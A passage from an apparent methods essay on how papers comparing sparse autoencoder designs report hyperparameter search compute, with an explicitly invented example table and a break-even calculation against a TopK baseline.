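Shared defaults also give established methods an advantage that is hard to measure. A paper that compares a new SAE with TopK can use Gao and colleagues' learning-rate rule and AuxK settings without repeating their sweeps. If it counts all the compute for its own search but none for the baseline's, it overstates the compute the new design needs relative to TopK. Dodge and colleagues note that it is often impossible to tell how much past experience has narrowed the range of settings to search for a popular method.

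Someone choosing a method today should count only the runs they still have to do, but a comparison of development costs should include the original hyperparameter search for both methods.

### What an SAE paper would have to report

Few papers give readers enough information to do either count. In Dodge and colleagues' sample of 50 language-processing papers from 2018, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of tries and 8% gave the ranges searched. A total for the whole project, such as the 20 GPU-days in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, is more informative than the compute for one run. But it doesn't show how the compute was divided between the new design and the baselines, so readers can't apply the break-even rule.

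A short table would be enough. Here is an invented one for two designs at an L0 of 64:

| | Baseline | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 4 | 10 |
| Runs that failed | 0 | 2, both halfway |
| Runs finished but discarded | 3 | 7 |
| Runs kept | 1 | 1 |
| Search space | Learning rate, 0.0001 to 0.001 | The same, and balancing weight, 0.1 to 10 |
| Settings taken from earlier work | AuxK loss | AuxK loss |
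| Expected explained variance, best of 2 runs | 78% | 75% |
| Expected explained variance, best of 4 runs | 79% | 80% |

The new design's ten attempts used as much compute as nine full runs, against four for the baseline. To break even, it therefore has to use at most 1/2.25 as much compute per run as the baseline. This assumes all the runs were full size; if they weren't, the table needs a row for their size. The last two rows show that the new design also needs more than two tries to reconstruct better than the baseline.

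Experimenters should also report how they chose the winning run, since the run with the lowest error may not be the most interpretable. If they searched by hand, they can't calculate the expected scores properly, but they can still report the number of runs and the range they tried for each setting. Most of this information is already in the training logs, so reporting it takes no extra compute. Equal-budget scores may require more baseline runs, and a team without enough compute to do those at full size could do them on small SAEs.
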